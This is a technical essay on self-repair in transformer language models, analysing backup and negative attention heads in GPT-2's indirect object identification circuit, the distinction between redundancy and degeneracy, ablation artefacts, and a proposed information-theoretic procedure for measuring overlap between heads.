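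In another experiment, the backup heads received the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and they began to copy names. This shows that both groups can respond to the same signal. But bypassing the layers between them also removes whatever the name movers wrote from the backups' input, so the experiment is partly another ablation of the name movers.

A later layer can reduce an error only if it can infer something about the correct answer from the residual stream, because the model has no access to the answer itself. The hypothesis therefore predicts no repair when the missing component supplied information that no later layer can recover. If later heads had the same information and ability as the missing component, and no sign that its job had been done, their failure to respond would be evidence against the hypothesis.

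Rushing and Nanda mention some evidence against the idea that a model makes a series of small corrections to one guess. They observed that induction heads and previous token heads did not seem to benefit from self-repair, though they call this observation anecdotal. Gong and colleagues later weakened this evidence when they removed the main induction heads from eight models and found that other heads became more important in all of them. Tasks that require several steps in a fixed order are a more serious problem for the idea. For example, the S-inhibition heads prepare information for the name movers, and a model has no obvious way to carry out such a sequence through small corrections.

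Layers also partly cancel one another's output when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the stream in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Averages for neighbouring layers were typically between −0.15 and −0.3. The pattern was absent early in training and developed gradually.

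They then scaled one layer's contribution up or down before the next layer read it. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more. Removing it completely sometimes made the next layer's output point towards the missing contribution. In many of the most important directions, the next layer's response was close to −1, so it subtracted about 1 unit for every unit the previous layer had added.

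This is a problem for a version of iterative inference in which every layer moves the guess closer to the answer. Patrawala and colleagues propose instead that one layer produces several possible features and the next removes those that do not suit the context, but they have not tested this directly. A looser version of iterative inference could include such corrections. Gupta and colleagues found something similar in the four smaller Pythia models, where the right name's lead peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell, but in the two largest models it was highest at the output.

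Correction between neighbouring layers cannot explain all self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, but Patrawala and colleagues did not find this correction there. The correction is also strongest in earlier layers than those where Rushing and Nanda measured most of the repair.

### Damaged inputs and damaged components

A language model can often answer correctly even if its prompt contains misspellings or missing words. In these cases the input is damaged and the model's components are intact, although the result resembles self-repair from the outside. Garg and Beck (2026) studied such cases in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* and distinguished them from compensation after an internal ablation.

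Two small transformers without MLP layers were trained to continue arithmetic sequences, using only undamaged examples. They were then tested on whether they could still continue new sequences correctly after some of the numbers had been replaced. Five existing models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, were given prompts damaged by deleting words, replacing them, scrambling letters or inserting irrelevant sentences. Their accuracy fell as the damage increased, but they still answered many of the damaged prompts correctly.

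To trace the recovery, they ran a model on the damaged prompt and restored the activations at one position to their values for the undamaged prompt. In the first layer of the larger arithmetic model, this changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much at damaged positions as at undamaged ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring undamaged positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The existing models showed the same shift.

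The recovery relies on information that remains elsewhere. In the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, a model can lose the 6 and still find the next number, because it can infer the rule from the other numbers. When answering an ordinary question, a model may also draw on facts it learned in training. This redundancy is in the text or the model's knowledge, so the model can recover without needing one head to take over another's work.

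In one experiment, Garg and Beck removed four, six or all eight heads from one layer of the arithmetic model while it processed damaged sequences. Averaged over the layers, accuracy stayed close to its level with all the heads in place. The recovery therefore doesn't generally seem to depend on any one layer's heads, though the average could hide a layer that matters. The experiment doesn't show whether other heads compensated or whether the missing heads were doing little.

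Ordinary text contains typing errors and interruptions, so training also gives a model some practice in coping with damaged input. It gives no comparable practice with missing heads unless it includes dropout. Garg and Beck trained the arithmetic model further on sequences in which half the numbers were damaged. Before this extra training, the model still answered half the questions correctly when 40% of the numbers were damaged. Afterwards, it did so when 90% were damaged.

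### Is the repair an artefact of the ablation?

An ablation can put a model into an internal state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may be an accident of how a model reacts to such states. They first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but found that LayerNorm's contribution was a side effect of dividing by a smaller number. Other mechanisms might be side effects too.

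Ahmad and colleagues show that an ablation can also do something other than remove a signal. Suppose a neuron activates at 3 on a true statement and at 1 on a matching false one. On their scale, each replacement value is then a different dose for each statement.

| Activation set to | λ on the true statement | λ on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 (the average) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
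| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Only setting the neuron to 2 removes its information. Zero ablation makes the true statement look more false than a real false statement does, and exaggerates the neuron's normal signal on the false one. Later units then respond to a reversed or exaggerated signal, so a researcher who thinks of the neuron as missing will misjudge the repair. The dose is more extreme when the two normal activations are closer. With activations of 2.2 and 1.8, zero ablation gives doses of −10 and 10.

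Milder methods reduce the problem. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed, or changing a head's output only along selected paths. Compensation also occurs under less artificial disturbances. Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines cover the range of activations that real statements produce, and the corrections between layers that Patrawala and colleagues found occur without any intervention.

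Quantization provides another test, because it stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory but leaves every component running. Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of ten name-copying heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the score fell by only 0.54. They deliberately used a crude form of quantization, so the loss is larger than careful quantization would cause. The result still shows that a model can compensate for components that work badly, as well as for those that have been removed.

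These replies show that the later components' responses are real, but not that training produced them to protect the model. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect puzzling because it guards against damage that never happens in normal use, and so seems to waste parameters. They speculate that training may occasionally break a component, which would favour models that can manage without it. There is no waste to explain if the repair is a by-product of erasure and copy suppression, which are already useful in the intact model because they hold back predictions that earlier components have made too strong.

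## Which relation describes backup components better

When a language model recovers from an ablation, some components produce more of the lost output and others only stop opposing it. Redundancy and degeneracy are both relations between parts that can do the same job, so neither term describes a component that never does the job. Four tests help to sort the cases:

- Structure: do the two components have nearly identical weights, or weights that turn inputs into outputs in nearly the same way?
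- Baseline: do they act alike on the task before any ablation?
- Divergence: do they act differently on other inputs?
- Double ablation: does removing both reveal a loss that removing either one alone does not?

Redundant components have the same structure and do the same job under all conditions, whereas degenerate components differ in structure and can do the same job under only some conditions. Either relation can produce a hidden loss, so double ablation shows that two components interact but not which relation they have. For degeneracy in the control of movement, Paclet and Duprat similarly require researchers to find several solutions that produce the same behaviour, describe how each is organised, and test them in contexts for which they were not selected.

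The table shows how the tests apply to the main cases of compensation. The first three rows are about the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small.

| Components compared | Same structure? | Alike before ablation? | Diverge on other inputs? | Hidden loss? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers with one another | Similar copying, different connections | Yes | Probably | Masked by the backup heads | Near-redundancy |
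| Name movers and backup heads | Partly similar | Only weakly | Yes | Yes | Degeneracy |
| Name movers and negative heads | No, their outputs are opposed | No | Yes | Yes, but neither negative head takes over the copying | Neither |
| A head and LayerNorm | No | No | Yes | Yes, when LayerNorm's divisor is held fixed | Neither |
| A head and erasing neurons | No | No | Yes | Inferred from the neurons' changed contributions | Neither |

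### Name movers and their backups

The three name movers are the best candidates for redundancy in the IOI circuit. In the intact model, they all attend to "Mary" and raise its logit, and they all copy names in general. But they are not fully interchangeable, because only head 10.0, which runs one layer after 9.6 and 9.9, can respond to the others' output.

Their weights also suggest different connections. Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how closely the output of each component in a model matches what later components read. (He did not take part in the IOI study by Wang and colleagues.) The measure is

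C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix through which one component writes to the residual stream, R is the matrix through which another reads from it, and the bars stand for the size of a matrix. C is 0 if the reader ignores everything the writer adds. Rotating a head's internal coordinates changes its matrices but leaves both its effect on the stream and C unchanged. A structure test should therefore compare what two heads' weights compute, since heads with different weights can compute exactly the same thing.

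Two redundant heads in the same layer would have the same C with every other component. When Richard Wang grouped heads into communities by their connections, one community contained two of the three name movers, so the third must be connected differently. Sharing a community doesn't show that the other two are duplicates, because that community also contains all five induction heads, which do a different job in the IOI task.

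Double ablation doesn't clearly show how much the name movers compensate for one another, because removing all three reduces the model's performance so little. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the backup heads first, then remove the name movers one at a time and together.

The backup heads differ from the name movers more clearly. In the intact model they contribute far less to the score, and only four of the eight attend and write much as the name movers do. On more general text, Rushing and Nanda sometimes saw backup heads move names too. So the two groups share an ability but use it under different conditions, which fits degeneracy.

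A backup's low activity would not by itself rule out redundancy, because one of two identical pumps may also be idle. But the pumps could be swapped without changing anything, and most of the backup heads could not be swapped with the name movers. These backup heads are in later layers and respond to the name movers' output, while a name mover could not respond to a head in a later layer.

Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. About 47% of the joint damage (0.9/1.9) therefore appeared only when both groups were ablated.

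### Compensation without a replacement

Double ablation can reveal a hidden loss even when neither component can do the other's job. Suppose one head copies a name, a later head suppresses whatever earlier heads copied, and the score is the sum of all contributions.

| Removed | Copying head | Suppressing head | Everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Copying head | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
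| Suppressing head | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the copying head lowers the score by 2.5, and removing the suppressing head raises it by 2. If the two effects were independent, the score without both heads would be 3 − 2.5 + 2 = 2.5. It is actually 1, which is 1.5 lower than expected. This difference equals the amount by which the suppressing head reduced its opposition when only the copying head was removed, even though the suppressing head never copied anything.

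The suppressing head is not a real backup, because removing it after the copying head is gone raises the score from 0.5 to 1. Removing a backup at that point would lower the score. The negative heads in GPT-2 small mostly follow the pattern in the table, though Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 pushed slightly towards the right name after they removed the name movers, so it may have replaced a little of the lost output.

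The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are better candidates for degeneracy with each other than with the name movers. Both suppress words that earlier components have predicted, and 11.10 suppresses them more when 10.7 is missing. So on this task, a head can belong to a degenerate pair and also compensate for heads whose job it cannot do.

LayerNorm can magnify evidence for "Mary" that is already in the residual stream, but it cannot retrieve the name from the sentence. An erasing neuron cannot either, because an MLP neuron reads only one position. Some of the late units that Ahmad and colleagues studied may also add positive support of their own. Such a unit could be degenerate with the ablated component if it produced that support by doing the same job in another way.

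Calling all self-repair "degeneracy" would therefore overstate how often one part replaces another. Gong and colleagues found that the eight known backups supplied slightly less than half of the compensation among heads.

### Evidence for redundancy

The strongest evidence for redundancy comes from pruning, in which researchers permanently remove parts of a network. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reports that researchers could remove 70–90% of BERT's heads with minimal loss of performance. A translation model kept 92% of its performance with 17% of its heads.

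A head may be removable because a copy of it remains, because a different head overlaps with it in function, or because the test didn't need what it does. Many yeast genes look dispensable in one growth medium but matter in another, and a head could similarly matter only for text outside the test. Pruning results alone don't show which explanation is right.

Merging two heads would be a stricter test, because the merged head has to do the work of both. If two heads in the same layer attend to the same tokens with the same weights, a single head could replace them by writing the sum of their outputs. In GPT-2 small, however, one head can write in only 64 independent directions, and the sum may need up to 128. The merged head can reproduce the sum exactly only if the sum needs no more than 64.

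Wang and colleagues noticed that each type of head in the IOI circuit has several copies, which suggested redundancy to them, but their closer measurements show that the copies differ. On ordinary web text, the duplicate token head 0.10 attends to earlier occurrences of a word only when they are nearby. Among the induction heads, 5.8 and 5.9 have much less distinct attention patterns than 5.5 and 6.9. Heads of one type can therefore do similar work on the IOI sentences but behave differently on other inputs.

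Individual neurons are closer to being copies. According to Bi and colleagues, Doimo and colleagues showed in 2022 that wide networks form groups of neurons with nearly identical activations, which is direct evidence of near-redundancy. Vedant Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a random sample of the neurons in an intermediate layer supports other tasks almost as well as the whole layer. This shows that information is spread widely, which could also happen if neurons with different responses carry overlapping information.

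Nearly identical neurons are redundant in structure, but they need not be backups for one another. If two identical neurons add their contributions, deleting one halves their combined output. A researcher would have to double the remaining neuron's output weight to restore it, because a model with fixed weights cannot make that change itself.

### What "functional degeneracy" means in the 2026 study

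*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) calls a network functionally degenerate if many combined changes to its weights barely affect what it computes. This is an approximate form of the parameter-space degeneracy studied in singular learning theory. It does not require two identifiable parts that can do the same job.

They trained small networks, called students, to reproduce the output of a fixed network with 10 hidden neurons, called the teacher. The students had between 3 and 20 hidden neurons. For each trained student, the researchers followed these steps:

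1. Find the directions of change in the weights that affect the student's output most. One direction can involve every weight in the network.
2. Rebuild the student using only the most influential directions.
3. Count how many directions it needs to reach a chosen level of performance.

They call this count the behavioural recovery rank. Each neuron added to the student brings 21 parameters. Each one raised the rank by about 10.8 while the student was narrower than the teacher, but by only about 1.7 once the student was wider, so most of the additional parameters were unnecessary for the task.

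Three pruning methods kept more and more parameters as the student grew, even beyond the teacher's width. If the surplus consisted of idle neurons, they could have been removed without harming performance. Matveev and colleagues conclude that the surplus is spread across combinations of weights rather than located in individual neurons. Readjusting the output weights after pruning closed much of the gap, as it would if neurons shared work as the two identical neurons do. However, the experiment did not test whether the surplus neurons were near-copies.

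The results come from small networks without attention heads. On images of handwritten digits, the rank kept rising with network width, so the levelling off may depend on how simple the task is. The study is a reason to be cautious about treating heads or neurons as the natural units of redundancy in transformers, but it does not show whether backup heads are redundant or degenerate.

### Are any two heads degenerate?

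No two trained heads are likely to compute exactly the same thing, so a purely structural definition would count every pair that shares a job as degenerate. Paclet and Duprat raise this problem for biological parts, and their functional reading only partly solves it. Two heads with different weights will almost certainly respond differently to some input, so requiring them to diverge somewhere rules out very few pairs.

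Requiring the components to share a job excludes much more. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes four heads in the first layer of a transformer and shows how removing them affects accuracy on a test task.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| One of the four | 59.6% to 83.1%, depending on the head |
| All four | 15.1% |
| Four other heads from the same layer | 84.7% |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 12.9% |

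The losses from removing the four heads one at a time add up to 36.6 percentage points, but removing all four together causes a loss of 69.2 points. About 47% of the joint loss therefore does not appear when the heads are removed individually. The four control heads have no comparable joint effect, so this relation does not hold between arbitrary heads.

The four heads run in parallel, so none of them can respond to another's removal, but accuracy can still stay the same when some are removed. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever its score is above zero, and four heads each add 1 to a score that would otherwise be −0.5. The model answers correctly as long as at least one head remains, even though each remaining head contributes the same amount as before. This would be the simultaneous overdetermination that Mueller describes. Measuring the score as well as the accuracy would show whether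 the heads in the experiment work this way.

The objection is correct that calling two heads "degenerate" conveys little on its own. Exact redundancy is an extreme that trained heads rarely if ever reach, so it is more useful to report how much two heads overlap, on which output, and how far they differ elsewhere. The output also has to be specific, because nearly every head contributes to "some change in the logits" and calling two heads degenerate on that basis is trivial.

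### Is standing by a backup head's function?

The word "backup" suggests that a head exists in order to replace another. A part's function can mean what it contributes to a system, or the effect that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A backup head contributes to the right answer after the name movers are removed, but this doesn't show that training produced the head for that purpose.

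McDougall and colleagues define backup heads by their behaviour, as heads that respond to an ablation by imitating the ablated head. This definition does not cover how the heads arose. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that they arose from dropout, which would have rewarded the model for working with parts missing.

Training without dropout involves no ablations, so it does not favour heads that respond to them. But a name mover's output can be weak on some ordinary sentences, and training could favour another head that contributes more on those sentences. The response to an ablation would then be a stronger form of this useful division of labour. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the observations that the backups respond gradually when the name movers weaken and that they also move names on general text. A more direct test would check whether the backups contribute more on ordinary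 sentences where the name movers contribute little.

The negative heads also have a plausible use in the intact model. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident, which might help it avoid confident errors, though they caution that this effect may be incidental. They also hypothesize that negative heads form to correct early components that copy words too readily. On either account, the head's part in self-repair is a side effect of a function it serves while the name movers are intact.

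"Backup" is a reasonable name for a head that does more of a job when another head is missing, as long as the name describes only that behaviour. It is misleading for LayerNorm, erasing neurons and negative heads, which do not take over the job.

### Gradient descent as selection or design

Edelman and Gally expected degeneracy from natural selection and redundancy from engineering. Gradient descent, which trains a transformer by repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the model's error, has features of both. Engineers choose the error measure and the architecture, including the number of identical slots for heads. But nobody assigns a task to any head, and training keeps whatever arrangement reduces the error.

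Gradient descent resembles selection in this respect, and Edelman and Gally's explanation of why degeneracy accumulates applies to it too. If several arrangements of heads can produce the right name, nothing in training requires one head per task or removes overlap just to make the network tidier. Wang and colleagues' remark that training is unlikely to select perfectly redundant modules is consistent with this.

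However, genes and attention heads come to overlap in different ways. Duplicated genes start out identical and diverge through mutation, whereas attention heads start with different random weights and some of them come to do similar work. If two heads in one layer started with identical weights, they would receive identical training updates and stay identical, apart from random effects such as dropout. Random starting weights prevent such exact copies from arising.

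Gradient descent also treats surplus parts differently from evolution. Mutations can destroy a spare gene without harming the organism, so evolution tends to lose complete duplicates. In gradient descent, suppose two weights, a and b, contribute a + b to an output that should equal 1, and the error is (a + b − 1)². Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so if they start at 0.1 and 0.3, they finish at 0.4 and 0.6. Both weights remain, but neither is a backup because the output needs both.

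Edelman and Gally's other claim, that selection requires degeneracy, applies less well to transformers. Selection needs a population of variants, whereas gradient descent calculates how to change a single network. Overlapping heads might still help a network learn new tasks without losing old ones, but the ablation experiments do not test this.

### What a single ablation can show

Rushing and Nanda consider a head that has a large direct effect but whose removal changes nothing, and ask whether it is irrelevant or important but compensated for. The answer is clearer if we separate contribution from necessity. The head contributes to the intact model's output, but the model does not need the head to produce that output.

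A large loss after ablating one component is evidence that the model, with its other weights fixed, depends on that component for the chosen output and under the chosen replacement. The component may only prepare information for others rather than do the job itself. A small loss is evidence that the model can work without the component on the inputs tested, but not that the component was idle or that anything else does the same job.

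Researchers can still map circuits despite this uncertainty. Rushing and Nanda point out that researchers often need to know only whether a component is important, and that a few components are usually far more important than the rest. These few remain easy to find even if self-repair hides part of their effect. Researchers are more likely to miss components near the threshold for inclusion, and components used in narrow tasks on which repair may be complete.

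Wang and colleagues use a minimality criterion that a component can meet without being necessary. A component meets it if removing some set of other components makes that component matter. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. Removing one changes nothing, so both would fail a test of necessity. Both meet the minimality criterion, however, because removing either one causes a failure once the other is gone. All the heads in the 26-head IOI circuit met the criterion, each with an effect of at least 1% of the model's original score.

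Even double ablations can miss a component that matters. If any one of three components is enough to do a job, the loss appears only when all three are removed. Gong and colleagues describe such effects as interactions. For two components, the interaction is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. Three components can have a further interaction that removing pairs does not reveal.

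Gong and colleagues' method avoids testing every combination, which quickly becomes impractical. Removing all three name movers changes a candidate head's ablation effect by the sum of its interactions with all seven non-empty subsets of the name movers (three single heads, three pairs and the full trio). One comparison therefore gives their total, but does not show which subset is responsible.

Under ablation, the mismatch between an IOI circuit without backups and the full model was 0.47. Adding the heads that this method ranked highest reduced it to 0.24. About half of the mismatch remained, so the circuit still lacked components that matter only when others are missing.

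## Computing the measures for a transformer

The perturbation procedure of Tononi and colleagues is better suited to a transformer than to a living brain, because a researcher can disturb any head, leave the others alone, and repeat the same run as often as necessary. But there are four obstacles: the heads form too many subsets, entropy is hard to estimate, a model without randomness can give infinite values, and artificial noise can push the model into states it never normally reaches. Researchers could overcome all four for a small family of heads, but each solution involves a choice that affects the result.

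### Too many subsets

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. R compares the single heads with the whole system, so it needs values for only 145 of them. In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) study an index with the same form as R and point out that the computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of sources. They add a measure of vulnerability, which requires equally little computation and compares the total information with what remains when each source in turn is left out.

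The index and the leave-one-out measure can disagree. Suppose that any two of three sources reveal a fact but no single source does. The index then counts the information as synergy, although removing any one source loses none of it. Single sources and leave-one-out sets lie near the two ends of the curve that defines D_N, so using both gives a first look at the curve and takes little compute.

Computing D_N requires an average for every subset size, which is more manageable for a small family of heads. For example, the three name movers and eight backup heads of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit have only 2,047 non-empty subsets, so a researcher can test them all. The result describes only that family, not the whole model.

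For larger families, a researcher can sample subsets by putting the heads in random order and perturbing the first head, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. The first k heads are a random subset of size k, so each ordering gives one value for every size, and adding up the gaps gives one estimate of D_N. The average over many orderings approaches the true value. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 bits, the average of 100 orderings has a standard error of 1 bit. For 144 heads, 100 orderings require 14,400 subsets instead of 2 × 10⁴³.

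Researchers use the same method to estimate Shapley values, which divide a joint result among contributors according to the average amount each adds when they join in random order.

Both measures include the information that the whole system carries, so sampling subsets doesn't remove the need to measure the largest one. If the system is all 144 heads, this means disturbing every head at once, and the model would then hardly function. Measuring only a small family of heads avoids this problem too.

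### Estimating entropy

Entropy is easy to compute for Gaussian variables. If d variables have the covariance matrix Σ, then

H = ½ log₂[(2πe)ᵈ det Σ]

where det Σ, the determinant, reflects how much space the cloud of values fills. A transformer is not linear, but its response to a very small disturbance is nearly so. A researcher can find how sensitive each output is to every head with one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. Matrix arithmetic then gives MI^P for any subset without running the model again.

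This shortcut is seriously limited for studying backups because it rules out the negative values of R that a backup can produce by masking the effect of another part. In a linear system with independent Gaussian noise, R is never negative, since each added element contributes no more than it would alone.

For nonlinear systems, Paclet and Duprat suggest estimators based on nearest neighbours, which make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For each sample, the estimator measures the distance to a near neighbour using both variables together, then counts how many samples lie within that distance in each variable alone. If the variables are unrelated, many samples will be close in one variable but far apart in the other. The fewer such samples, the higher the mutual information.

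These estimators need a lot of data when there are many dimensions. A head in GPT-2 small writes in 64 dimensions. If its outputs fill all of them, halving the distance between neighbours takes 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) times as many samples. The estimates also cannot rise much above log₂ N bits for N samples, and the same kind of limit affected the entropy estimates for large Boolean networks.

### Why a deterministic model needs declared noise

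Given the same text and the same head outputs, a transformer always computes the same logits. If a researcher disturbs the heads in S and holds everything else fixed, the state of S therefore determines the output exactly. When the values are continuous, S determines the output to unlimited precision, so the mutual information between them has no upper bound. Paclet and Duprat warn that a nearest-neighbour estimate of it would keep growing with the number of samples.

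Their remedy is to add weak noise to everything outside S as well. The information attributed to S then depends on the ratio between the two amounts of noise, so they require researchers to report this ratio and hold it constant. It is simpler in a transformer to add noise N to the recorded output. Mutual information is the entropy of the noisy output minus the entropy that remains when S is known:

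MI^P(S;O+N) = H(O+N) − H(O+N given S)

Once S is known, O is a fixed number or list of numbers. Adding a fixed number to the noise moves it without spreading it out, so the only remaining uncertainty is that of the noise itself:

MI^P(S;O+N) = H(O+N) − H(N)

This result also solves most of the estimation problem, because the formula no longer includes the 64 dimensions of each head. The researcher only has to estimate the entropy of the output, which may consist of two or three scores.

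The noise level still has a large effect on the result. Suppose a disturbance produces a normally distributed logit difference with a standard deviation of 1. The mutual information is 3.33 bits with output noise of 0.1, 6.64 bits with noise of 0.01, and 9.97 bits with noise of 0.001. The declared noise sets how far apart two outputs must be to count as different. As in the worked example with four elements, changing the noise can also reverse which of two systems has the higher D_N, so a researcher should report results at several noise levels.

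The one natural source of randomness in a language model is the sampling of the next token according to its probability. Using the sampled token as the output would avoid an arbitrary noise level, but it would hide most of the effects of interest. Wang and colleagues measured a 5% fall in score without the name movers. If the choice is only between "Mary" and "John", that fall lowers the probability of "Mary" from 97.2% to 96.7%, so the sampled name would carry only about 0.0002 bits of information about whether the name movers were present.

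### Keeping the perturbation realistic

The 1999 procedure injects noise of the same variance into every element. A head's normal outputs do not vary equally in all 64 dimensions, so much of this noise would go in directions the head rarely uses. Later components might then respond in ways they never do on real text. If the noise increased the norm of the residual stream, LayerNorm would also shrink every other contribution.

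Resampling a head's output from another prompt avoids this problem. The disturbance is larger for heads whose output varies more across prompts, so the result measures each head's influence over its normal range rather than its influence per unit of noise.

Resampling several heads at once creates another difficulty. If each head takes its output from a different prompt, one name mover may write "Anna" while another writes "Peter", a combination that would be unusual in normal operation. If all the heads take their outputs from one prompt, the combination is realistic, but the disturbances no longer meet the 1999 procedure's requirement that they be independent.

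A compromise is to choose one replacement prompt and toss an independent coin for each head in S to decide whether it computes its output normally or takes its output from the replacement prompt. The model then never has to combine more than two prompts. Each head has a switch with two positions, like the parts in the earlier two-part example, so its switch can carry at most 1 bit.

### Choosing the output set

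A single logit difference is a convenient score for an ablation but a poor output set for these measures, because it has only one dimension. A head can only raise or lower it, and mutual information does not depend on the direction, since the output is equally uncertain either way. A name mover that raises the logit difference by 1 and a negative head that lowers it by 1 therefore look like copies of each other.

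Recording scores on several tasks under the same perturbation can distinguish such heads. In a made-up linear example, heads A and B each raise the score on one task by 1 per unit of injected noise. A also raises the score on a second task by 1 per unit, while B may raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged. As in the earlier example, the injected noise has a variance of 1 and the output noise a variance of 0.01.

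| Effect of B on the second task | R with the first task only | R with both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Same as A (+1) | 2.83 bits | 3.33 bits |
| None (0) | 2.83 bits | 0.49 bits |
| Opposite to A (−1) | 2.83 bits | 0 |

R is the same in every row when it is computed from the first task alone. When it is computed from both tasks, R stays high only if B acts like A in both. If the two heads act in opposite ways on the second task, changing A affects the two scores in a different pattern than changing B does, so the heads carry separate information.

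The perturbation must show when a head is active as well as what it can write. Inserting the same artificial vector into a head on every task would have much the same effect whether or not the head is normally active there. With the switches, the researcher instead tosses a coin once for each head and uses the result on every task. If the coin lands tails, the head loses what it would normally contribute to each prompt, so a head that is idle on a task leaves that task's score nearly unchanged.

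The result depends on the choice of tasks, because adding tasks on which two heads differ lowers their R relative to the information they carry. Paclet and Duprat also advise giving two output sets a similar number of independent dimensions when comparing them. Otherwise the values can differ simply because one set can hold more information.

### A procedure for the name movers and backup heads

This procedure is a proposal, and its settings are starting points. It applies the measures to the 11 heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues identified as name movers or backup name movers.

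1. Choose three tasks. The first is IOI, scored as the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The second is a repeated sequence of random tokens, scored as the logit of the correct next token minus that of another token in the sequence. The third uses phrases like "All's fair in love and", scored as the logit of "war" minus that of "love".
2. Take one prompt from each task and a replacement prompt of the same form but with different names, tokens or words.
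3. Give each of the 11 heads a switch. When it is on, the head computes normally. When it is off, its output at the last position comes from the replacement prompt. All other components always compute normally, so they can respond.
4. Run the model on each task with all 2,048 combinations of switches and record the three scores.
5. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 logits to each score. Repeat the analysis with 0.1, 0.5 and 1.
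6. Calculate MI^P for each of the 2,047 subsets, using the runs in which every head outside the subset is on. Then calculate R and D_N.
7. Repeat step 6 using the runs in which every head outside the subset is off.
8. Repeat everything for 200 sets of prompts, and report the averages and how much the values vary.

Each set of prompts takes 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 forward passes, or runs of the model, so 200 sets take 1,228,800. Most of this computation would be repetition, because all 11 heads are in the last three of the model's 12 layers. The researcher can compute the first nine layers once for each prompt and then recompute only the last position in the remaining three.

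Step 6 needs no further runs. For a subset of k heads, the three scores take one of 2ᵏ sets of values, and the noise turns each set into a small Gaussian cloud. The researcher calculates the entropy of all these clouds combined and subtracts the entropy of the noise. Step 7 uses the same runs, so a second resting state adds almost no computation. Using both resting states is important because R for a perfect backup, as calculated earlier, was negative with both parts on at rest and positive with both off.

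Each prompt should be analysed separately before the results are averaged. Pooling the prompts would make differences between sentences look like effects of the heads. Paclet and Duprat make a related point about nonlinear systems, where degeneracy describes one starting configuration and its surroundings. If the values vary widely between prompts, an average alone would be misleading.

The noise must be neither too weak nor too strong. Without noise, almost every combination of switches would give slightly different scores, so each head would carry 1 bit and k heads would carry k bits. R and D_N would both be zero, even for heads with nearly identical effects. With very strong noise, the scores would carry no information about the switches, and both measures would again be zero. Between these extremes, a switch that moves one score by two standard deviations of the noise carries about 0.49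 bits, and one that moves it by four carries about 0.91 bits.

Gong and colleagues found that a backup head contributes 0.21 logits on average without the name movers, and that removing all three name movers lowers the score by 0.28 logits. These figures are slightly below and slightly above 0.25 logits. The three name movers, which write most of the answer, might therefore carry little information about the IOI score while the backups are on, and more when the backups are off.

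Before trusting the results, a researcher should test the procedure on cases with known answers:

- Two exact copies. Replace head 9.9 with two heads that each write half of its output. The two must have equal values in every subset, and adding tasks must not separate them.
- An artificial standby. Add a component that writes the output of head 9.9 only when that head is off. With weak noise, R for the pair should be negative if both rest on and positive if both rest off.
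- Independent parts. Add artificial components that each change a different score directly. R and D_N should be zero.
- A switch with no effect. Use the original prompt as its own replacement. All the information values should be zero.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a control of this kind for a different test in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. The model had to copy a token from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer after the other. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. Their method for comparing circuits detected this difference, which made its failure to find one elsewhere more credible.

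### What grouping heads does to the result

A researcher can reduce the number of subsets by switching several heads together as a block. If each of the 12 layers is a block, there are 4,095 subsets instead of 2 × 10⁴³. But the measures then exclude all overlap and synergy inside a block. Paclet and Duprat note that moving the boundaries between blocks changes the value of D_N even though the system has not changed.

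The four elements at different angles from the earlier worked example show how large this effect can be.

| How the elements are grouped | R | D_N |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate elements | 5.67 bits | 5.34 bits |
| 0° with 90°, and 45° with 135° | 5.67 bits | 2.83 bits |
| 0° with 45°, and 90° with 135° | 4.69 bits | 2.35 bits |

In the second row, R stays the same because the elements inside each block do not overlap. In the third row, some of the overlap is between elements in the same block, so R no longer includes it. D_N falls in both cases, partly because it is a sum over subset sizes, and two blocks have fewer possible subset sizes than four elements.

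Two blocks are too few to distinguish the measures, because D_N for a two-part system is exactly half of R. If a researcher put all the name movers in one block and all the backups in another, D_N would give no information beyond R. The researcher could still tell whether the two groups overlap, but not whether the overlap is better described as redundancy or degeneracy.

Comparing several groupings can show where the overlap lies. If R falls sharply when we treat the name movers as one block, much of the overlap was among the name movers. If R hardly changes, most of the overlap must be between the name movers and the backups, or among the backups.

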